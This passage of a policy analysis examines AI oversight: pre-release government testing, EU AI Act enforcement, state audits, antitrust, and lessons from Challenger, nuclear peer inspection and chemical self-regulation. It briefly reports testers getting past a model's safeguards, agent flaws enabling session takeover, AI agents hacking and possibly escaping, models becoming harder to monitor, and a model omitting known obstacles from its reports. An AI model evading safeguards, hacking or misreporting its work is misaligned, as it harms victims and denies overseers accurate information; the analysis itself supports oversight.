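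The British and American institutes changed their stated purpose more than their tests. Both had already tested models for cyber and biological risks, and both kept their access to unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The clearest loss was in work on discrimination, which ministers excluded from the British institute's focus. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed references to fairness from an agreement with the American institute's research partners.

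### Testing a model before release

Government testing of this kind starts with a voluntary agreement. In August 2024 the American institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after release. Each company supplies a version close to the one it plans to sell. Government testers choose and run the tests, then tell the company what they found. The company decides whether to fix the model, delay it or release it unchanged.

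The British and American AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The American testers used publicly known techniques and got past its built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes published their results on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. Other companies' models had similar weaknesses at the time, so delaying this one would have cost Anthropic sales without making the public much safer.

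OpenAI described a quicker response in September 2025. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later tested the released version. It found two flaws that, combined with another attack, could let someone take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. The repair cost little and the flaws would have alarmed customers, so a company that cared only about profit would also have fixed them. Neither case shows whether an institute's findings could stop a profitable launch.

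### The European code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice explains how they can do so. Independent experts chaired the drafting from September 2024, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment. National standards bodies had no vote on the code, although they do vote in the committees that write the technical standards for high-risk systems. Model developers had separate workshops with the chairs, which Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access. The Commission published the final code in July 2025.

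Signing is voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign have to show in another way that they comply with the Act.

A company that follows the safety chapter examines at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Officials and independent experts chose these main risks, but the company decides how much risk is acceptable and supplies most of the evidence. It tests the model, normally brings in outside evaluators, and reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. After release, it monitors the model and reports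 serious incidents, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The time limit starts only when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

### The Commission's powers and their use

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and, under *Article 92* of the Act, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Under *Article 93*, it can ask the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

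A separate regulation, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), sets out how an evaluation works. The Commission specifies what access it needs and by when. It can ask for the source code, the weights, and access that lets it inspect and alter the model's state while using it. It can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators were doing, which keeps the company from learning which tests to prepare for. When it chooses outside experts, the Commission considers whether they had a contract with the company or another AI provider in the previous 12 months.

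The regulation also lets the company object to an expert who lacks independence and gives it at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. But if a model poses an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep it off the market before opening formal proceedings. These rules combine the technical access that a professional evaluator would want with the due process of regulatory logic.

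So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. By 31 July it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes supervision before August as "very cooperative" and dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in Europe, so he has first-hand knowledge of the process but sees it from their side.

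In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the AI Office had found that the documents the companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient. On 6 November the Commission sent further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

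The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Portuguese journalists in November that requests for information always come first and that investigations were also possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her remarks suggest that the Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings, although press reports used the word "investigation". Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted in mid-October that the Commission had found no violation and imposed no penalty, and the Commission does not appear to have announced either by early December.

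It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the hacks fall outside it. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official's reply that the Act does not apply during testing but starts to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

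The official's argument makes sense as policy, because an attack harms its victim whether or not the attacking model is on sale. It is weaker as a reading of the law, since many of the duties concern models that a company has placed on the market. In Edelman's research, employers were the first to interpret a vague law, whereas here the regulator has offered an early interpretation that widens the companies' duties. A court may have to decide whether that interpretation is right.

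A different part of the Act, a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, took effect on 2 December. Lawmakers defined the harm themselves, and violations can cost a company up to 7 per cent of its turnover. Yet the Commission relied on an older law, the Digital Services Act, when it sent questions to Apple, Google and Meta that day, as The Brussels Times reports in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The guidelines on the ban were still in draft.

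### Independent audits under state law

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about any critical safety incident, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks the law. SB 53 does not require an independent audit, but Illinois's SB 315 and newer Californian legislation give independent auditors a role.

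The value of an audit depends on the standard the auditor applies. The invented company described at the beginning requires extra safeguards if its model completes 5 of 20 practice intrusions. An auditor checking compliance with that policy would accept the company's definition of the risk and work from the company's records of both test runs. The auditor would ask staff which run counted and why, then report whether the company had applied its own rule. The auditor might criticise the company for ignoring the second run, but would have no reason to ask whether five intrusions was a safe threshold.

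If an audit report is public, customers and journalists can respond to it even when the state does nothing. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays may fear losing a client, but approving a dangerous model also risks the auditor's reputation. The audit laws are too new for there to be a record of what auditors find or how states respond.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

Companies have also promised similar checks without a law requiring them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce the accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police".

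Two weeks earlier, in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see what a test of a finished model would miss, such as a warning that managers overruled. But their independence depends on whether the company can end the arrangement or stop them from publishing. METR's agreement for its risk report, which left the companies no editorial control, is a useful minimum standard.

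| Routine | Who defines the risk | Who supplies the evidence | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing by agreement | The institute, within its mandate | The institute, using a model the company supplies | The company decides |
| EU code and AI Act | The code names the main risks; the company sets acceptable levels | Mostly the company, though the Commission can run its own tests | Required changes, withdrawal or a fine |
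| State-mandated audit of a company's own framework | Largely the company | The company, with checks by an auditor | Publicity or legal action, depending on the law |
| White House accord | The company | The company and its external auditor | No legal penalty |

The accord's methods are closest to those of the audit laws, but it lacks their legal force. A company may still keep its promises under the accord to protect its reputation or avoid stricter laws. These motives would weaken if the public lost interest or a rival broke its promise without consequences.

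### Competition law and cooperation on safety

Competition law enforces a market logic, because it generally assumes that customers benefit when rival companies decide separately. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output. This is a problem for labs that want to slow down together, because an agreement to delay new models also restricts what customers can buy.

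*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes several ways for labs to cooperate, including testing one another's models, sharing incident reports, pooling computing power and pausing development at an agreed threshold. These carry different levels of legal risk. A joint pause most resembles a restriction of output. Incident reports should be easier to defend, unless they reveal a competitor's plans or prices.

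Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter useful cooperation. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators to clarify what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. That year, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

Good intentions may be a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers competing on price would do inferior and dangerous work. The court replied that antitrust law leaves no room for the argument that competition itself is harmful. In effect, it gave market logic priority over the profession's standards. Labs that agreed to a pause would need a better argument, for instance that their cooperation makes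 products safer without protecting profits.

Antitrust law has not prevented all cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum share information about threats. A company could also cite antitrust law as an excuse to avoid a commitment it doesn't want, which would be a hijacked logic. One test would be whether cooperation increases after regulators declare a particular practice legal.

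Felstead proposes new legislation, modelled on existing rules for sharing information and joint research, together with guidance from regulators. Such an exemption should be narrow, because large labs could otherwise use safety as a reason to exclude smaller ones. It could cover test methods and incidents but exclude prices and launch dates. If a government ordered a pause, companies would not need an agreement with each other. This may be one reason the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" addressed their request to the American government.

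### Anthropic and the defence department

In early 2026 the American defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to remove restrictions on its models. The department wanted AI suppliers to permit any lawful use. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei supported military use of AI in general but refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

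He argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which is a professional judgement about the technology, but on surveillance he appealed to democratic values and warned that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered personal data. The department's position was that the military should decide how to use its tools within the law, without needing a supplier's permission. Both sides could therefore claim to be defending democratic government, Anthropic on the basis of citizens' rights and the department on the basis of elected leaders' authority.

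The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that could let an adversary sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a different law while it considered the case. These interim rulings concerned how the government had treated Anthropic and left open whether a supplier or the military should set the limits on use.

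The dispute is evidence against the view that Anthropic abandons every commitment once it becomes expensive. Its military contract was worth up to $200 million, a small part of its revenue, but the designation also threatened its business with other defence contractors. However, refusing to drop the safeguard may have helped Anthropic keep staff and attract customers who shared its concerns. The case also shows a weakness of voluntary oversight. A company has less reason to cooperate with government testers if another part of the government may punish it for keeping a safeguard.

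### Staff, data and regulators' independence

Government evaluators have recruited from the companies they assess. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the British institute, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the American institute, had also been a researcher at OpenAI. These recruits know how to test a frontier model and which of the developers' excuses to distrust. They may also share their former colleagues' view that catastrophic risks deserve more attention than discrimination. But ministers announced the British institute's narrower focus, so recruitment may not have caused it.

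The European Commission gets some of its advice from a Scientific Panel. Most of the panel's members work in universities, and all must declare their interests, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, model monitoring, and AI that improves itself. Four weeks later the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their models were becoming harder to monitor. The panel's scientists may have prompted that question, although officials could have planned to ask it anyway.

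Regulators' dependence on company data is a more immediate problem than their agreement with company views. Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several organisations and researchers warn that the Act's strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results.

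The Commission has few people for such checks. Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*), and the evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With so few staff, officials may have to accept a company's account even when they doubt it.

European officials rejected voluntary documents as insufficient and interpreted the Act broadly. Neither decision helps the companies, which suggests that the officials have not simply adopted the developers' views. The American case is more mixed, since CAISI has an official duty to promote the industry it tests. Professional norms have entered government in both places, mainly in the form of red teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities. The best test of independence would be for the Commission to evaluate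 a model with full access and publish how its results differ from the developer's report.

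## Comparisons with older industries

Most arrangements for overseeing AI are only a few years old, so nobody knows which of them will survive a serious conflict. Older industries have been through such conflicts. In spaceflight, nuclear power, chemicals, auditing and medicine, expert judgement has come under commercial or political pressure, and researchers have studied what protected or weakened it.

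### The Challenger launch decision

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from a booster rocket because rubber seals in one of its joints failed in the cold. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C), the temperature of the seals on the coldest previous flight. Managers at NASA challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its advice.

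The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers who approved the launch had followed the rules. She had at first suspected misconduct, and the decision does look like commercial logic defeating professional logic in a single evening. She reached her conclusion after studying NASA's internal documents and the transcripts of the official investigation, and conducting her own interviews.

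Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger disaster begins years before the launch. Engineers had designed the booster joint assuming that gas would not damage the seals. When a seal came back partly eroded in 1981, they ran tests, found that it could withstand more erosion than that, and classed the risk as acceptable. Each time a later flight caused worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, documented their reasoning and sent it to their superiors, who approved it. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually starts treating a warning sign as normal.

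Pressure to keep to the launch schedule influenced what people at NASA considered normal, though nobody ordered them to break a rule. Professional norms also worked against the engineers the night before the Challenger launch. NASA expected numerical evidence, but the data linking cold to seal damage were incomplete, and gas had also leaked past a seal on a warm day. The engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous, when a more cautious rule would have made the managers prove that it was safe.

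Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, objected that Vaughan's emphasis on culture understates the role of power, since managers overruled engineers who had asked them to wait. Documents written before the accident support Vaughan's account because they show the gradual acceptance of damage, while the final meeting supports Perrow's because it shows that managers could end the argument. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting damage from insulating foam, which suggests that the pattern did not depend on the managers of 1986.

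An AI company could follow the same path if it compared each model only with its previous release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which omitted known obstacles from its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did, but one release is too little to establish such a pattern. A series of releases, each slightly worse on the same test and each justified by the absence of harm so far, would be much stronger evidence.

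The US Navy dealt with a similar problem by separating responsibilities. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, the Navy lost about one submarine every three years to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. It then created the SUBSAFE safety programme, and had lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine by the time of the commission's report. Managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and another office enforces compliance. At OpenAI, by contrast, safety staff recommend safeguards and executives decide. Better engineering may explain part of the Navy's improvement, and the Navy has no rival about to launch a competing product.

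### Safety and institutional logics on the railway

Professional logic does not always favour caution. *How logical is safety?* applies institutional logics to workplace accidents, drawing on interviews with 22 managers at a railway construction and maintenance company. The researchers matched statements about safety to Thornton's ideal types and found 34 that reflected professional logic, 28 corporate and 26 market.

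One manager used his expertise to refuse work near live electricity, whatever the client wanted. Others used theirs to justify skipping procedures, because skilled workers take pride in getting the job done. Managers higher up tolerated these shortcuts until something went wrong, then cited the rules to protect themselves.

Market logic could also either harm or help safety. Competition had reduced the price of one contract to 60 per cent of its former budget, and a foreman worried about the effect on safety. But a public client treated bids from companies with good safety standards as if they were cheaper, so employees had a commercial reason to work safely. A government buying AI systems could favour bids from developers that pass independent tests in the same way.

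The study contains little about regulation. Six statements seemed to reflect state logic, but the researchers excluded them because they could not tell whether the rules came from the law or the company. The company's human resources manager chose the interviewees from employees who had volunteered for safety research, which probably favoured people who cared about safety.

### Peer inspection in nuclear power

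In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on well over 100 interviews to study how the industry changed. The title refers to the risk that an accident at the worst-run plant would turn the public against all the utilities.

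The National Commission describes how INPO worked around 2010. A team of about 20 people, some on loan from other utilities, inspected each site every two years. Each inspection took five to six weeks, including two at the plant, and ended with a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, at a private meeting, INPO's president revealed all the grades to the chief executives of the 26 utilities. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting, and a 5 led to a shutdown.

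Nuclear utilities had financial and regulatory reasons, as well as fear of embarrassment, to earn good grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Their mutual insurance company could see the grades and charged well-run plants less. It also required members to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight. INPO reported serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which could close a plant.

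The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. Starting in December 1984, INPO's peer inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy them, but the plant kept running until the NRC shut it down in 1987. An INPO panel then condemned the company's plan for reopening, and several executives lost their jobs.

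The industry's performance improved. In World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's president, James Ellis, says that a typical reactor's output rose from 63 per cent of its maximum in the 1980s to about 91 per cent in 2010. The average reactor went from seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell by a factor of six.

These figures don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. No comparable group of American plants operated without it, and regulation became stricter over the same period. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants. Commercial logic also helped, because a reactor that rarely shuts down sells more electricity. A safer AI model may likewise be a better product, but customers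 may dislike its most important safeguards.

Ellis attributes INPO's success partly to its independence, which in Ellis's presentation slides includes independence from its own board and members. But the board consists entirely of utility executives. The regulator and the insurer probably did more to keep INPO honest than its formal structure did.

### A voluntary code in the chemical industry

Chemical companies also feared for their shared reputation. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Jennifer Nash compared trade associations' environmental codes and found that such codes emerged in industries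 that citizens and government distrusted.

Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much pollution a company had to eliminate. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements. Frontier safety frameworks have a similar weakness when they describe a process but let the company decide what risk is acceptable.

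King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used emissions reports that federal law required from factories, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. The programme had 130 participating companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996. For each facility and year, King and Lenox calculated

E = Σ (w × e)

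where e is the number of pounds of a chemical released and w is a weight for its toxicity, added up over 246 chemicals. The weight is the inverse of the amount whose accidental release required emergency action. That amount was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

Large factories tend to pollute more than small ones, so King and Lenox also estimated E*, the emissions expected from a facility of the same size in the same line of business that year. They subtracted this from the facility's actual emissions, E, to measure how much dirtier or cleaner it was than its peers. They then averaged these scores (E − E*) for each company and compared the yearly progress of members and non-members, controlling for factors such as company size and public visibility.

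Members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for all stable differences between companies, but that stricter test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that the programme made members worse, but they are more confident that it didn't make them better.

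Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half during the study. If the study had not compared members with non-members, the association could have presented that fall as proof that its code worked. INPO's performance figures lack such a comparison, so the evidence that Responsible Care failed is stronger than the evidence that INPO succeeded.

Some doubts remain because members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier, and the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to companies outside it. The National Commission attributes the programme's success to peer pressure, but King and Lenox's data show no success on emissions.

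The programme seems to have benefited the companies more than their neighbours. King reports in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that it raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern. This is an example of decoupling that benefited companies financially. An industry representative quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) replied that the association had since replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification.

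Companies in both industries shared a reputation, so that alone cannot explain why nuclear inspection had more force. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that a whole industry suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each company to leave the effort to others. King and Lenox suggest that INPO avoided this because it had fewer members, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC could punish those who did not cooperate.

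### Auditing and medicine

American law requires listed companies to have an independent accountant examine their accounts, so an auditor can cause serious trouble for a client by refusing to approve them. AI safety researchers lack this power. Auditors also need a licence, which they can lose.

These protections did not keep commercial logic out of the profession. Thornton, Candace Jones and Kenneth Kury (2005) traced a shift in accounting from a fiduciary logic, centred on the auditor's duty to people who rely on the accounts, to a corporate logic, centred on the growth of the accounting firm. In the 1970s, under pressure from antitrust authorities, the profession dropped its bans on competitive bidding and advertising. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, reported that consulting and similar services grew from 13 per cent of the largest firms'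 revenue in 1981 to about half in 1999.

In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron had used complex partnerships to hide debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. The scandal destroyed Andersen, which had approved Enron's accounts.

The wider evidence that consulting fees corrupted auditors is mixed. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditors more for other services made larger discretionary adjustments to their earnings. But Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) found no link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. Both studies compared clients with one another, so neither could detect whether the new logic had made auditors more lenient towards all of them.

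Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect accounting firms. The same conflict of interest can arise under the new state laws on AI audits, because an auditor who also sells a developer advice or software has more to lose from a critical report.

Two logics can coexist for decades within a licensed profession, as science and care have in American medicine. Dunn and Jones (2010) studied the language of medical education and found that attention to each logic rose and fell, but neither displaced the other. Different groups supported each one, and their disputes continued within the institutions that trained all doctors. Licensing and the accreditation of medical schools may have helped the two logics coexist by giving both sides a reason to stay in the same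 profession, although the study did not test this.

The coexistence of science and care in medicine is a better model for relations between AI safety and AI ethics than between safety and profit, because science and care are both professional ideals. Licensing did not protect doctors from outside pressure, since professional logic lost its dominance of health care in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Whether AI development is a profession

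A fully developed profession has specialised knowledge, control over who may practise, duties it can enforce, and tasks that the law reserves for its members. AI developers have specialised knowledge and judge one another's work through peer review, but they have little of the other three. Anyone may train a model, and a developer who violates the ACM's code of ethics can lose their membership and still keep their job.

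AI companies have a professional logic but lack the institutions of a profession. If a safety researcher refuses to approve a model, the company can ask someone else or release it without approval. The researcher's influence depends on scarce skills, the loyalty of colleagues and the company's own rules.

Licensing every AI engineer would be a poor remedy. Experts don't agree on what an examination should cover, and the tests for dangerous capabilities change faster than a licensing board could revise its syllabus. Andersen's failure also shows that a licence is not enough when the holder's income depends on pleasing the client. It would be more useful to license only the evaluators whose signature the law requires before release, provided that the developer could not replace them for giving an unwelcome answer. Nuclear regulators also licensed the plants, so they could enforce their demands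 against the company as well as its staff.

### Insurers as private regulators

Insurance could provide some of this discipline without a new profession. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers sometimes reduce harm by inspecting customers, setting safety conditions, paying for research and charging careful companies less. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the paper's research.

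The main objection is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. In the earlier example of the incentive model, a week of testing was worth $10 million to a company facing a possible $2 billion loss, so it tested when waiting cost $6 million. If an insurer covers $1.5 billion of that loss, the week is worth only $2.5 million to the company, and it skips the test.

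The insurer would save an expected $7.5 million if the company tested. If the insurer can verify the test and cuts the premium by that amount, the week of testing is again worth $10 million to the company, so the company tests. Insurance therefore weakens caution unless the premium accurately reflects verified testing.

Insurance can make a company more cautious than it would be uninsured if the company could not pay for all the damage it might cause. Without insurance, a company with only $500 million to lose would value the week of testing at $2.5 million. Requiring it to buy cover for the remaining $1.5 billion of damage, at a price that reflects its conduct, would raise that value to $10 million. Trout thought in 2025 that a $20 billion liability could bankrupt several AI start-ups. OpenAI and Anthropic have since gained access to far more capital, so this argument now applies better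 to smaller developers. Insurers might still correct overconfidence at the largest companies if they estimate the risks better than the companies do.

Insurers do not yet play this role for the most serious risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that insurers were retreating from AI cover for fear of multibillion-dollar claims. Trout expects existing policies to cover most small accidents but to exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. He estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. He therefore proposes that governments require catastrophe insurance, ideally from a specialised mutual insurer owned by the main AI developers.

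His earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), uses nuclear power as a precedent, but the comparison is weaker than it appears. The mutual insurer that rewarded good INPO grades covers damage at the plant, such as contamination and lost power. American law caps liability for harm to the public at the maximum insurance available to the industry, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains. But utilities had valuable property of their own to protect from an accident. A model that helps someone attack a hospital may leave the developer's computers undamaged, so the developer's loss depends on courts, customers and regulators.

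### The same conditions in AI development

| Condition | What happened in older industries | AI development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed practitioners | Licences gave auditors legal power but did not keep out commercial logic | Absent |
| Safety decisions separate from schedule and income | The Navy separated them; NASA in 1986 and auditors before 2002 did not | Partial: outside evaluators exist, but executives usually decide |
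| Few enough companies to watch one another | Utilities could discuss every plant in one room | Present |
| Shared consequences of failure | Both utilities and chemical companies feared for their industry's reputation | Partial: an incident brings scrutiny to all labs, but rivals may gain customers |
| Sanctions from outside the industry | The NRC could close a plant; Responsible Care relied on its own members | Partial: the EU can restrict a model or fine its developer, but had announced no penalty by early December |
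| Independent data on harm | Public emissions records exposed the weakness of Responsible Care | Partial: outsiders test some models, but nobody has a full record of incidents |
| Insurers who reward safety | Better INPO grades reduced premiums | Partial for ordinary losses, absent for catastrophes |

The small number of AI companies is of limited help because they compete directly. INPO could borrow inspectors from other utilities because the utilities had little reason to compete for one another's customers. An Anthropic engineer inspecting OpenAI would see a rival's secrets. The National Commission saw the same difficulty in copying INPO for the oil industry, where companies also guard their technology and fear antitrust claims. Inspectors for AI would therefore have to come mainly from organisations that do not sell models.

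AI models also change faster than nuclear reactors. INPO inspected the same reactors every two years, and those reactors used a small number of known designs. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and an inspection lasting five to six weeks would have taken up most of that time. Inspectors could examine how a company makes release decisions, since those routines last longer than any model. They would still need quick tests of each new model, or they might approve a good procedure that overlooks a new danger.

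Researchers also disagree about how to measure harm from AI. There was similar disagreement about chemicals. King and Lenox compared their toxicity weights with a newer set from the federal environmental agency and found a correlation of only 0.43. But they had records of how many pounds of each chemical every factory released, so anyone who preferred other weights could repeat the calculation. AI has no comparable record of incidents and near misses. Regulators could start keeping one without first settling whether a cyberattack is worse than discrimination.

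### Choosing cases to suit a conclusion

Supporters of self-regulation by AI companies can cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and opponents can cite Responsible Care or Enron. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the research that draws on nuclear power for domestic safety rules as "quite optimistic". A review of comparisons with auditing might have found more pessimism.

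The National Commission reports two further failures. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities adopted a voluntary plan for managing coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of it. Both cases support the view that self-regulation needs outside enforcement, but the National Commission was arguing for that view.

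Famous cases are also unusual, because scholars study disasters and surprising successes more often than uneventful industries. NASA had launched 24 shuttle missions before Challenger's last flight, and anyone who studied only that flight would find its warning signs clearer than they seemed at the time. Vaughan reduces this problem by following the earlier decisions, but a study of one organisation cannot show how often normalised risks end in disaster.

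A fairer comparison would choose cases by a rule set before anyone looked at the results. Researchers could list every American trade association that promised to police its members' safety between 1950 and 2000, record which had outside sanctions, independent data and insurers, and then compare members' accidents or emissions with those of non-members. Many cases would drop out for lack of data. King and Lenox studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many others.
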